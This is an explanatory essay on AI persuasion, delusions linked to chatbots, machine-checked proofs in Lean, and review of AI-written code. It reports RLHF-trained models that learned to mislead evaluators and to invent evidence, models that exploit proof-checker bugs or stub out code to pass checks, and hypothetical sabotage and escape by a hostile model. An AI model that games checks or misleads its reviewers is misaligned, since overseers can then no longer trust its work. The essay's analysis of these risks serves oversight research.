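Selecting replies for their effect also made them less accurate. The researchers trained a model on past conversations to predict how far a reply would change the listener's mind. At each turn another model drafted at least 12 replies, and the listener saw only the one with the highest predicted effect. With open models that had no other training in persuasion, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. The drop in accuracy was small, but it happened without anyone asking for false claims. Optimising an output for approval can introduce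 errors in the same way.

The falsehoods do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up facts, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. More likely, the falsehoods appeared because a model pushed to produce many facts runs short of true ones.

In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether listeners felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. True and false claims were associated with about the same amount of persuasion. These listeners were worryingly similar to the reviewers who accept good and bad plans at the same rate. But they were members of the public who heard dozens of claims in a few minutes and had no particular reason to check them. An evaluator can spend a day on the same claims and look up the sources.

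In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford calls the finding that AI persuades mainly through evidence and argument good news for human rationality. The results on accuracy make that too optimistic, since people can respond well to evidence only if it is mostly true. Still, he is right that it matters how the persuasion works. Readers who check the facts can catch a persuader that relies on false claims, but they would have nothing to check if a message worked like hypnosis.

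### Why a sceptic expects a ceiling

Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist, has long argued that people are much harder to fool than most commentators suppose. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, he says that if listening to others had done people more harm than good, they would have evolved to stop listening. He says they instead evolved to check whether a message is plausible, whether its arguments are sound and whether its source has been reliable, which he calls open vigilance.

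Mercier doubts that better writing will change much, because people's attention is limited. There are already more articles on any subject than anyone will read, and another thousand would also go unread. He also agreed with his interviewer that AI's persuasiveness will probably level off not far above that of the most persuasive humans. On this view, people who notice that they are easy to trick mostly stop changing their minds. But Mercier said he knew little about language models, and he was speaking before either of the large experiments appeared.

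His forecast of a ceiling has held up fairly well so far, since AI beat the best individual debater by about four points. The point about attention is a good reason to doubt that chatbots will easily swing an election, but it doesn't help evaluators, whose job is to read what the model wrote. The experiments resemble oversight in this respect, because participants were paid for their attention.

Participants did badly at catching false claims, although they lacked the clue that Mercier thinks people rely on most, which is knowing who is speaking and whether that source has a reputation to lose. Telling them that the speaker was an AI might not have made much difference, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite an experiment in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. The evolutionary argument also allows for a good deal of deception, because listening to others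 only has to benefit people on average. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* of Mercier's *Not Born Yesterday* agrees that writers exaggerate how gullible people are but doubts that vigilance makes deception rare or unsuccessful.

### Delusions that nobody set out to cause

Some people have come to hold much stranger beliefs through talking with chatbots that had no instructions to persuade them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines the conversations of 19 of these people, who exchanged about 391,000 messages with chatbots, an average of roughly 20,000 each. About half of the logs contain a new pseudoscientific theory, such as a method of travelling faster than light, and about half contain discussions of whether the AI is sentient.

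*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports that users and their families had sent to a support group. Clinicians judged that 102 of them described delusions, and in 50 of those the chatbot had endorsed the beliefs. Many people had lost jobs or relationships, and four reports described suicides. Only 5.9% of the reports mentioned an earlier psychotic disorder, but they did not cover medical history systematically, so other users may also have had one. The reports came only from people who believed a chatbot had harmed someone, so they cannot show how common such harm is or whether chatbots caused it.

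The developers' figures give a better idea of scale. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. According to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), more than 900 million people used ChatGPT weekly by February. At the same rate, about 630,000 of them would show such signs each week. But the estimate includes people who would have been ill anyway, and OpenAI warns that even an accurate test for something so rare may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

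Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Anthropic's Claude models to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They found a severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality in 0.076% of the conversations, and signs that some distortion had happened in 0.048%. They regard the second figure as a minimum, since a user who acts on a false belief may never come back to mention it.

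In most of the troubling conversations, the chatbot agreed too readily with what the user already believed, and the belief grew as the user built on each confirmation. The chatbot rarely invented claims outright. Users also rated conversations with at least a moderate potential for such harm more favorably than usual, which should worry developers who train on ratings.

It is still uncertain how much of the harm comes from the chatbots. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) compared two explanations using the chat logs of 19 people with delusions. In one, the chatbot only echoes the user. In the other, its messages also influence what the user writes next. The second fitted the data much better. Users had the stronger immediate effect, but the chatbots' influence on them lasted longer. The chatbots also tended to stay consistent with their own earlier delusional messages,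 which kept the ideas going.

This shows that a chatbot's delusional messages help to predict the user's later ones, but not that they cause them. For example, a developing manic episode could make a user write in a way that draws out the chatbot's agreement and also make the user's next messages more delusional. An experiment could settle the question, but Mehta and colleagues point out that running one would be unethical. The most reasonable reading is that chatbots make some people's delusions worse, and that nobody knows how many of those people would have become ill without them.

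Harm of this kind is weak evidence that AI can talk people into anything. A chatbot that agrees with everybody will confirm one user's theory of physics and another's fear of being followed, but both users already had those ideas. An AI that could talk people into anything could persuade either user of a claim it chose itself.

Developers can also reduce the habit through training. OpenAI reports that clinicians who compared answers to difficult mental-health conversations found 39% fewer undesirable answers from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o.

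### Anyone, and anything

AI has now out-persuaded every kind of human that researchers have tested it against, but this doesn't show that it can talk every reader into every claim. The experiments measured average movement on political questions where a reasonable person could go either way, and in 2026 the debaters had picked those questions because they seemed winnable. People may move less on views they hold more firmly. Bailey and Torres (2025) report that about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. That was roughly four times the effect of a typical political advertisement, but it would have left most of them likely Trump voters.

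*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that AI can also persuade people of false claims. But an evaluator usually judges something that can be checked, such as whether a program works, and opinion polls are a poor guide to such judgments. Experiments on advice with known right answers are a better guide.

In the 2025 experiments, giving the model information about the listener so it could tailor its message added less than half a point to the persuasive effect on average. The information was fairly thin, mostly the person's age, politics and stated reasons, and a model with a long memory of someone would have far more to draw on.

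AI systems have become more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues note that early systems were on average no more persuasive than people, and that recent ones beat champions. Clark reports in *Import AI 422* that the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory tested models on about 9,000 people and also found that more capable models were more persuasive, although some small models did well.

Making models larger would, by itself, be a very slow way to reach unlimited persuasion. In the 2025 experiments, each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with about 1.6 more points of persuasion. At that rate, another 10 points would take about two million times as much computing power. Changes in how developers refine a model after its initial training can matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o released about seven months apart differed by 3.5 points. Hackenburg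 and colleagues estimated an effect of 15.9 points from combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training they had tested, or 26.5 points among people who had started out opposed. They also mention theories that human psychology sets a hard limit on persuasion, but nobody has found where that limit would be.

All of these figures come from short conversations between people and a model they had not talked with before. The people in Morrin and colleagues' reports had typically used a chatbot for about a year. No experiment has had a model try to persuade someone for that long, and the results of a 14-minute chat are weak evidence of what would happen over a year.

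## Mathematical proofs checked by machine

The chat experiments measured changes of opinion on questions with no agreed answer. Mathematical claims are different because people can often settle them with a check whose result does not depend on how well the author argues. Such checks are the clearest counterexample to the claim that nobody can rely on what an extremely persuasive AI writes. Computer scientists worked out much of the theory of these checks in the 1980s, assuming an author far more capable than any real AI.

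### Checking a prover of unlimited ability

An interactive proof is an exchange of messages between a prover, which argues for a claim, and a verifier, which decides whether to accept it. The prover has unlimited computing power and may lie. The verifier has only ordinary computing power, but it can toss coins that the prover can't see. The procedure must be complete, meaning an honest prover can make the verifier accept a true claim with high probability. It must also be sound, meaning no prover can make the verifier accept a false claim with more than a small, known probability.

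A verifier is sound if no series of messages from the prover, including messages no human would think of, has more than a small chance of convincing it of a false claim. Mathematicians can prove that a verifier has this property, and the limit then holds however well the prover can search for persuasive messages.

Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson devised a standard example in the 1980s. It uses graphs, which are sets of dots joined by lines. Two graphs count as the same if renumbering the dots of one can make its lines match the other's. A prover can show that two graphs are the same by supplying the renumbering. Showing that they differ is harder, because with 50 dots there are about 3 × 10⁶⁴ renumberings to rule out.

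Suppose a prover claims that a hexagon is a different graph from a pair of separate triangles. Both have six dots and six lines, with two lines meeting at every dot. The verifier, which can be a very simple program, does the following.

1. It tosses a hidden coin to pick either the hexagon or the triangles.
2. It renumbers the dots of that graph at random and sends the prover the resulting list of lines, such as 1–4, 4–2, 2–6, 6–3, 3–5 and 5–1.
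3. It asks which graph the list came from.
4. It rejects the claim if the answer is wrong. Otherwise it starts again with a fresh coin toss, and it accepts the claim after 20 correct answers.

The prover can answer by following the lines. In this list, a path from dot 1 passes through all the other dots before it returns, so the list came from the hexagon. An honest prover therefore always passes. For large graphs, finding the answer may take an enormous amount of computing, but the verifier only has to remember how its coin landed.

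Now suppose the prover is lying, and both graphs are hexagons with different numbering. After a random renumbering, every possible list is equally likely whichever hexagon the verifier picked. The list contains no information about the coin, so any prover, however intelligent, is right half the time. Its chance of giving 20 correct answers is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million.

That makes the verifier's approval very strong evidence. If only 30% of the claims that provers submit are true, a claim that passes 20 rounds has about one chance in 450,000 of being false. A model that submitted millions of false claims would eventually get one through, but 20 more rounds would cut each false claim's chance of passing to about one in a trillion.

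The prover could attach an essay to every answer without improving its chances of passing off a false claim, but this guarantee only covers a verifier that follows the rules. A person who read the essays might agree to reveal the coin tosses or skip the last ten rounds, so it is safer to have a program do the checking and tell the person only the result. There may still be an essay that would convince this person that two identical graphs differ, but it does no harm if the person never reads it.

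In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that interactive proofs exist for every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computation takes. But these problems can all be stated precisely in mathematics, unlike the claim "this plan will keep the successor under control." Researchers have proposed debate between AI systems as a way to extend the idea to questions that a human judge has to settle.

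### How Lean accepts a proof

Mathematicians who use AI mostly check its proofs without discussing them with it. They use Lean, a programming language in which people or AI systems can write proofs in enough detail for a computer to check every step. In *Lean*, their lecture notes for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Freer and Subramanian (2026) compare the language to cryptography, where a small trusted program checks what an untrusted party produces. Lean's trusted program, the kernel, has about 8,000 lines of code. Any other program, including a language model, can search for a proof by any method, and the kernel checks the result.

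One example is the theorem that encrypting a single bit twice with the same single-bit key gives back the original bit. Encryption gives 1 if the message and key differ and 0 if they match. The proof splits into the four possible combinations of message and key, and Lean computes each one. If both are 1, encrypting gives 0, and encrypting that 0 with the key gives 1 again. A model could surround this proof with flattery and false history, and Lean's kernel would still check the same four cases.

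For the same reason, selecting proofs for approval does no harm. A developer can generate a million attempts and keep whichever one the kernel accepts, because a correct kernel, unlike a human reviewer, doesn't miss errors.

Lean never accepts a false theorem if its logic is consistent and its software works. Nobody can calculate the chance of a bug in that software, whereas an interactive proof has a known probability of error.

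An untrusted author could also try to cheat by assuming the conclusion. Lean proofs normally rely on at most three axioms, or unproved assumptions. These axioms are, roughly, that equivalent statements are interchangeable, that equivalent descriptions such as 1/2 and 2/4 can count as one object, and that one can choose an element from any nonempty collection. Lean can list every axiom behind a theorem, including any the author added. The list also shows whether the proof contains "sorry", a placeholder for a missing proof.

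Another trick is to prove an easier statement under the theorem's name. Lean's developers offer a checking tool called *Comparator* to prevent this. A person writes a challenge file that states the theorem and leaves the proof blank, and the model supplies a solution file. Comparator then takes these steps.

1. It builds the challenge file inside a sandbox, which limits what the code can do to the rest of the computer, and exports the result as text.
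2. It does the same with the solution file.
3. It checks that the theorem is the same in both, including every definition that the statement depends on.
4. It checks that the proof uses only the axioms the person has permitted.
5. It runs the exported solution through the kernel. The user can add a second kernel, Nanoda, which other programmers wrote independently in a different language.

The result is trustworthy only if the person can trust the challenge file and everything it imports, the sandbox holds, and at least one of the kernels in use is correct. The person must also not have built the model's file on the same machine beforehand, because building a Lean file can run code that might alter the challenge. So a proof that has passed Comparator can be safe to rely on even though the file containing it was unsafe to open.

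### A proof that nobody had understood

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an internal model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the release included Lean versions of many of the proofs. One of the results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002.

*New series of proofs toward proving the Unique Games Conjecture* (2018) explains the conjecture in terms of colouring a network. Each connection between two dots has a rule by which the colour of one dot determines the colour of the other. If all the rules are compatible, one can easily find a valid colouring by picking a colour for one dot, following the rules from there, and trying another colour if they lead to a contradiction. The conjecture concerns networks where the rules are almost compatible. It implies that, with enough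 colours, no efficient algorithm can reliably tell a network where 99% of the rules can be satisfied at once from one where at most 1% can, assuming, as nearly all computer scientists do, that P is not equal to NP. It also implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating a standard approximation method is just as intractable.

The proof is a good example of a result that people can rely on without being persuaded by its text. The day after the release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that the proof had a Lean certificate but that apparently no human had yet understood it. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on the conjecture for many years. She found the paper so badly written that she could not read it without AI help, and many of its citations were irrelevant. She had to ask another OpenAI model what one central component was supposed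 to achieve, and the model combined claims from all over the paper to answer.

A referee who judged the paper by its prose might well have rejected it. The writing doesn't affect the Lean check, though, and the conjecture is now a theorem.

Other manuscripts in the release had no such protection. OpenAI withdrew three of them in less than 24 hours, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated a central argument and a construction used in two related papers. OpenAI also revised 14 others. The three withdrawn manuscripts came from a group without Lean proofs, according to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*.

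Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, but it reflects only the problems people noticed within a day, and few can have read much of the release by then. The mathematician Alex Townsend told Retraction Watch that OpenAI should have announced the manuscripts verified in Lean first. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found only one that had been checked in Lean, so readers of the other 29 still have to find any mistakes themselves.

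Even when a proof is correct, its authors may not understand it, which is a problem for a field that judges people by their papers. The program committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. In response, STOC adopted experimental rules for its 2027 meeting. An author may submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names, and an author must explain each one in a video. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

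The video tests the author's understanding more than the theorem's truth, since someone can explain a false proof fluently or have a correct proof they can't explain. That understanding is still worth asking for, because a Lean certificate doesn't show which other problems the same method might solve.

### Somebody still has to read the statement

Lean removes the need to trust the model, but a mathematician must still confirm that each formal statement matches the original problem. This is the main qualification, and SiliconANGLE (2026) made it in August when it covered an earlier set of OpenAI results. Confirming the statements is usually much less work than checking the proof. For the August results, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* counts twelve statements to read instead of 249 pages.

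But those few lines can be hard to read correctly, because their meaning depends on definitions elsewhere. Freer and Subramanian give an example from calculus. Lean's main library sets the derivative of a function to 0 wherever the derivative does not exist, so it can state the usual formula for the derivative of a power of *x* with no exceptions. For the square root of *x* at zero, the formula gives a slope of 0. The theorem is correct as Lean defines its terms, but a careless reader might conclude that the curve is flat there, when it is vertical. Freer and Subramanian recommend proving some simple consequences of a definition to see whether it behaves as intended, and asking someone other than the author to read the statement.

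The risk is greater when the model writes part of the statement. Someone might leave a blank for the answer to an open question, intending the model to fill in "true" or "false". The model could instead fill in the question itself and prove that the question is equivalent to itself, which is correct but doesn't answer it. According to Comparator's documentation, a challenge with blanks of this kind always needs a further check, possibly by a person.

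A recent dispute about physics shows how much can depend on the statement being proved. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that part of Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a firm mathematical foundation. The proof covers one half of a famous problem with a million-dollar prize. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists checked whether the Lean version of the proof, about a million lines long, matched the problem. They were satisfied that it did, although they said they did not fully understand the model's 1,147-page explanation.

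*The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* objects that OpenAI proved only a weak form of existence, which the official description of the prize problem explicitly excludes unless a solver also proves further properties. Edward Witten, who helped write that description, called the result a "very important milestone". These views are compatible, because an important result can still fall short of the prize. The two sides disagree about how to describe what the proof establishes, and neither side's case depends on finding an error in it. A press release can mislead people about what a proof establishes as easily as it could before Lean existed.

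### Bugs in the checkers

The other weakness is the checking software. *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (Hanson, 2026), posted in January 2026, presented a supposed proof of Fermat's Last Theorem only a few lines long. The theorem is true, but the proof was invalid. It relied on a malformed declaration, data that ordinary Lean code would never produce and that the kernel is not designed to handle. Two checking tools, lean4checker and SafeVerify, accepted the proof. A third, Comparator, did not, because it converts a proof to text and reads it back before checking it, and the malformed data did not survive the conversion. SafeVerify's developer published a fix within six hours.

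In the discussion that followed, Henrik Böving, who works on Comparator, explained that Lean in everyday use assumes a well-meaning user and cuts corners to run faster. That assumption may fail even if a model isn't trying to deceive anyone. Freer and Subramanian note that language models find workarounds, some of them unsound, to make Lean code compile.

Kernels have bugs too. People working with Claude found seven in the kernel of Rocq, another widely used proof assistant. A flaw in Lean's kernel allowed a fake disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about sequences of whole numbers, though reviewers who examined the code could see that it was not genuine.

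Two specialists in formal methods, the field that uses mathematical proof to check software, have bet $256 on whether a flawed AI-generated proof could get past both software and experts. One of them predicts that within a year, an AI-generated Lean proof of a supposedly significant result will pass Comparator and attract the attention of at least two experienced Lean programmers, who will need at least 48 hours to find the flaw. The flaw could be a misleading statement or a bug in the software. The specialist making this prediction argues that AI companies have strong commercial reasons to train models to write proofs that Lean accepts, and that such training tends to produce models that cheat.

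The other bettor also expects AI systems to find and exploit more bugs, but thinks experts will notice quickly. Code that abuses Lean usually has to do something conspicuous. Investigators can also examine the exported proof in many ways without running any of the model's code, and an exploit that survives one kind of inspection will often fail another.

If the pessimist wins, people will have reason not to treat Comparator's verdict as final, but that result will not come close to showing that AI can get any claim past any checker. Software is also easier to repair than a gullible reader. Once programmers fix a kernel, anyone can run all the old proofs through it again. A persuaded reviewer can reconsider too, but nobody can fix the reviewer's judgment and rerun every past decision. Using two independently written kernels also helps, because an invalid proof can pass both only if each has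 a flaw.

A bug matters more during training, because a company that rewards a model whenever Lean accepts its proof will also reward it for exploiting an undiscovered bug. The pessimistic bettor worries that a model trained this way to get past both the kernel and the company's monitoring would also be good at fooling people.

### Proofs about programs

Lean can also check proofs that a program meets its specification on every possible input, whereas tests cover only the inputs that somebody tries. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) describes doing this for cryptographic code written in the programming language Rust. A tool translates the Rust code into Lean, and people write a specification or take one from a library. People and AI systems then write the proofs, and the kernel checks them.

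One of the functions calculates how far to shrink a problem in each round of a cryptographic protocol. It returns the smallest of a fixed cap, the distance to the final size and, if another input is due to join, the distance to the size at which it joins. If the current size is 10, the final size is 4, the next input joins at 8 and the cap is 3, the function returns 2.

Klaus and colleagues stated six theorems about this function. In February 2026 an AI system called Aleph proved two of them: the result never exceeds the cap, and it never exceeds the distance to the final size. The other four still had placeholders instead of proofs, although a summary table lists all six under the heading "What was proved". Someone who relied on the table would be misled, but Lean's list of axioms would show the placeholders immediately.

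The theorem about the final size is also narrower than the description, because its formal statement covers only the case where no further input is due to join. Judging from the code, the same limit appears to hold in the other case, but the kernel hasn't checked that. Such gaps between a summary and a proof are ordinary, and a reader can find this one only by reading the formal statement.

Another limitation is that the kernel checks theorems about the Lean translation of the program, while customers run the Rust version. Klaus and colleagues cite an independent analysis which found that one of their two translation tools changes the meaning of certain kinds of Rust code, which they say they avoided. Some production code was too complicated to translate. In one such case, they rewrote its mathematical core as a simpler program. They then proved that none of its 13 arithmetic steps can overflow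 and that its result matches the mathematical definition, provided the numbers involved stay below a prime of at most about 4.3 billion. They describe the simpler program as equivalent to the original, but that equivalence rests on human judgment.

The AI systems were good at routine steps, such as following a program through its branches and doing simple arithmetic. People still had to choose the specifications and work out what stays true each time a loop repeats. The choice of specification matters most if the author of the code may be hostile. If the specification covers only the totals, a billing program could be proved correct and still send copies of the invoices to a stranger.

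Amazon has a practical way to deal with the translation problem in Cedar, its language for rules about who may access what. Freer and Subramanian report that programmers wrote a Lean model of Cedar in 1,700 lines, about a ninth the length of the Rust version that customers use. Writing the model and its proofs revealed four bugs that testing had missed. The proofs apply to the Lean model, so Amazon runs both versions on 100 million test inputs every night to check that the Rust version behaves the same way.

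## Code that is tested, run and only partly read

Few programs come with a formal specification like Cedar's, so for most software nobody can prove that the code is correct. *Vero* (2026) notes that people usually judge code from AI agents by running unit tests and reading some of it. A unit test runs part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the right answer. The test is an independent check, but only for the inputs somebody chose.

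### A million lines in eleven days

Bun is a toolkit for building and running JavaScript programs, with more than 22 million downloads a month. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had caused problems in Bun. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he did it. Sumner works at Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in the project looking good, but his post is fairly open about what went wrong.

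The Zig version had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude and read over the resulting guide himself. Up to 64 instances of Claude then translated the code at once, producing about 1,300 lines a minute at their peak. Two other instances reviewed each piece of code. They saw only the change, not the reasoning behind it, and had instructions to assume it was wrong. After 11 days, Sumner merged a change that added just over a million lines. He puts the cost at about $165,000 and thinks the same work would have taken three engineers a year.

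Sumner read "a lot of the code" side by side with the Zig original and checked that the Claude reviewers were catching discrepancies. He can't have read it all, because at two seconds a line, a million lines would take about 70 eight-hour days.

Sumner relied mainly on Bun's existing tests, which worked on both the old and new versions because they were written in TypeScript, a relative of JavaScript. On Linux, the 60,624 tests made about 1.39 million comparisons. He merged the new version only when every test passed on all six platforms. Nobody had deleted or skipped any tests, and he checked by hand that they were running.

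Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has used the Rust version of Bun since June. Willison (2026) confirmed this in July by finding the names of 563 Rust files in his copy of Claude Code. The general release followed on 20 August, according to Bun's announcement (2026).

### What got past the tests

The port introduced 19 known regressions (things that used to work and then broke), and Bun's developers have fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently.

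In one case, a line of Zig both added a file to a list used for updating web pages during development and checked the result. Zig's `assert` runs such a line in every build. The Rust version used `debug_assert!`, which is left out of the builds that users receive, so the file was never added to the list and live updates broke for some projects. An engineer comparing the two versions would have seen nearly identical lines.

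Another regression came from a placeholder. Claude set a storage size to 64 and left a comment saying the number was temporary, but nobody replaced it. As a result, Bun could store only 270,272 file names, down from 8.4 million, which was too few for some real projects.

Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, asks why anyone should trust the tests to catch errors in a million new lines when they missed so many bugs in the old code. Kelley created Zig and has fallen out with Sumner, but the question is a good one, because tests that missed memory errors in the Zig version can't show that the Rust version has none.

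Rust's compiler rules out many of those errors, however plausible the code looks. It is also an independent check, but about 4% of the new code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where Rust allows operations that the compiler can't verify. A Claude reviewer also caught a bug that the compiler had accepted, in which the code passed memory to another library and then freed it while the library still needed it.

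Prisma, a company that adopted the new version early, found that it behaved better than the old one under the conditions Prisma cared about. But Prisma added that the unsafe code still needed auditing and that developers should rework parts of the translation in pieces small enough for a person to reason about.

On balance the port seems to have gone well, since it also fixed 128 bugs that users could reproduce in the last Zig version. But porting is unusually easy to check, because the old program shows what the new one should do. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* says repeating it requires an extremely robust test suite and a motivated engineer who knows the code very well. A team that asks a model for a new program often has neither.

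### How a bug survives testing

Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, give a formula for the chance that random tests miss a bug. If the bug affects a fraction ε of inputs, the chance that *k* randomly chosen inputs all miss it is (1 − ε)ᵏ. For a bug that affects one input in 10,000, 1,000 tests would miss it about 90% of the time. Reducing that to 5% would take about 30,000 tests.

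Programmers can do better than random testing by choosing the cases most likely to fail, but they have to think of those cases. Amrollahi and colleagues give an example from SymPy, a Python library for mathematics. A function was supposed to list the derangements of a sequence, which are the rearrangements that leave no item in its original place, but it compared each candidate with the sorted sequence instead of the original. Given the sequence 1, 0, it would compare the candidate 1, 0 with 0, 1, find that every position differed, and accept the candidate even though no item had moved. The mistake has no effect on sequences already in order, and SymPy's own tests missed it.

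The paper describes six such bugs from widely used libraries, chosen for clarity from about twenty attempts, so they don't show how common the problem is. There is better evidence that weak test suites miss many faulty programs. *VeriBench* (Miranda, Daruru and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers have repeatedly had to strengthen the standard tests of AI coding ability because faulty programs were passing them. When one group expanded the tests for HumanEval, a popular set of programming problems, about a third of the solutions that had passed the original tests failed.

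That doesn't mean a third of all tested code is wrong. Amrollahi and colleagues also took 382 small programs that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 had written and that had passed their tests, and asked the same models to prove each one right or wrong. The models proved 66 correct and none wrong. They didn't prove the other 316 either way, but the researchers think most of those were probably correct.

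The formula also assumes that the bug is unrelated to the choice of tests. A hostile author could write a program that works perfectly unless its input contains one particular 64-bit number. A billion random tests would have about a one in 18 billion chance of including that number. Someone reading the code might notice the strange constant, although a clever author would try to disguise it. So reading can catch sabotage that testing would almost certainly miss, though it is a poor way to find a slip like the one with `debug_assert!`.

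Tests are also less informative if the model wrote them, because a model that misunderstands a task may make the same mistake in the program and its tests. Miranda and colleagues found something similar when they asked AI agents to translate Python programs into Lean and include theorems about what the programs should do. Lean accepted every file from two of the agents as well formed, but the agents' theorems scored only about 0.1 out of 1 for matching those written by human curators. The scores are rough because an AI judge gave them.

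Bun's test suite avoided this problem because it existed before the port. But Claude kept revising the code until the tests passed, and that process favours any code that passes, including shortcuts. Earlier, when the goal was to get the code to compile, Claude had put empty stand-ins in place of some functions that wouldn't.

### Selecting for what reviewers miss

Selection can make faulty code harder to catch even if the model isn't trying to persuade anyone. Suppose a model drafts 1,000 programs, of which 300 are correct. Of the 700 faulty ones, 600 fail a couple of simple tests and 100 fail only on harder inputs. A reviewer who runs the simple tests on all 1,000 programs catches 600 of the 700 faulty ones.

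Now suppose the developer runs the same simple tests first and sends the reviewer only the 400 programs that pass. The share of correct programs rises from 30% to 75%, but the reviewer's tests catch none of the 100 faulty ones, because those programs have already passed the same tests. Training on such tests can be worse than filtering with them, because it can teach the model to write more programs that pass simple tests and fail harder ones.

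*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) looked for this effect in small models of the time. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) trains a model on people's ratings, usually with an automatic stand-in for the raters. The researchers first watched students check programs and found that they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each. The researchers therefore rewarded a coding model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. A program counted as correct only if it passed the full set, which averaged 34 tests.

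Ten students with Python experience then judged programs written before and after this training, without knowing which were which. They had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. In a second task, 35 people had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage, along with its argument for the answer. Wen and colleagues tried two reward systems for that task, one trained on judgments of similar answers and the other on general preferences between chatbot replies.

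| Task | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Questions, reward from similar judgments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |

The share of correct outputs barely changed after training. In programming, the students' overall approval rate still rose by 14.3 percentage points, although they spent slightly longer on each program. Faulty programs usually failed the first test a student wrote before training, but could pass all of the student's tests afterwards. The later programs were also more tangled, so students relied even more on testing. When Wen and colleagues instead trained models on true correctness, the wrong outputs misled people far less often.

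Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious flaws in the training set-up behind these results. About a third of the programming problems were cut off before the end. The model also had to keep each program under 384 tokens (short pieces of text), which may have encouraged dense code even without any pressure to win approval. In the question task, the reward systems never saw the passage, so they could hardly reward correct answers. When Chandna and colleagues fixed one of the two question set-ups and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

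They did not repeat the programming experiment or the human study, and they accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. So the effect is probably real, but Wen and colleagues' figures are a poor guide to its size, especially for much stronger models and for engineers who have more than ten minutes to check the code.

### Comments and explanations

An explanation can help a reviewer find a mistake or make them less likely to look for one. In the question task, models defended wrong answers with invented evidence, which people found more convincing after the models were trained. One evaluator agreed with a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up.

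In code, the explanation is often a comment, which doesn't affect how the program runs. During the port, Sumner noticed Claude adding suspiciously long comments to defend workarounds. He told the Claude reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

A team that distrusts a model's comments could delete them all before review, but would lose the useful ones too. The comment on the placeholder was accurate, and acting on it would have prevented the regression. An explanation is most useful when the reviewer can check its claims. The Claude reviewer that found the freed memory said which library still needed it and when, and an engineer can look that up without trusting Claude.

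### Reading a program and running it

Suppose a model writes a backup program that will delete a company's files on a certain date. An engineer can read the code, notice the deletion and reject the program without being harmed. If the engineer misses it and installs the program, the company loses its files, as it would if the engineer had installed the program without reading any of the code.

The engineer who missed the trick holds a false belief, but only about one program, and will give it up once the files are lost. So evidence that reviewers accept faulty code is a good reason not to rely on their approval, but almost no reason to think that reading code is dangerous.

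If AI could talk people into anything, reading its code would be dangerous too, because a model could hide an irresistible message in the comments or even in the variable names. A team worried about this could strip the comments, rename the variables automatically and rely on the tests. But it would then be more likely to miss sabotage, such as a line that deletes files. Guarding against sabotage calls for reading more of the code, and for present models there is much more evidence for that risk than for irresistible persuasion.

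The most useful precautions are therefore about how the program is run. A company can limit which files the program can reach, keep copies of them elsewhere and try the program on a few machines first. Sumner merged the port in May but was not yet confident enough to release it. His team then went through 11 rounds of AI security review and tested the file-reading code on 100 billion automatically generated inputs, which led to about 15 proposed fixes.

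A trial run helps only if the fault shows up during the trial, or if the damage is small enough to undo. Relying on one is reasonable for a JavaScript toolkit, but much less so for a program meant to stop a dangerous model from getting out, because that program could run without trouble for months and fail the first time a model tries to escape.

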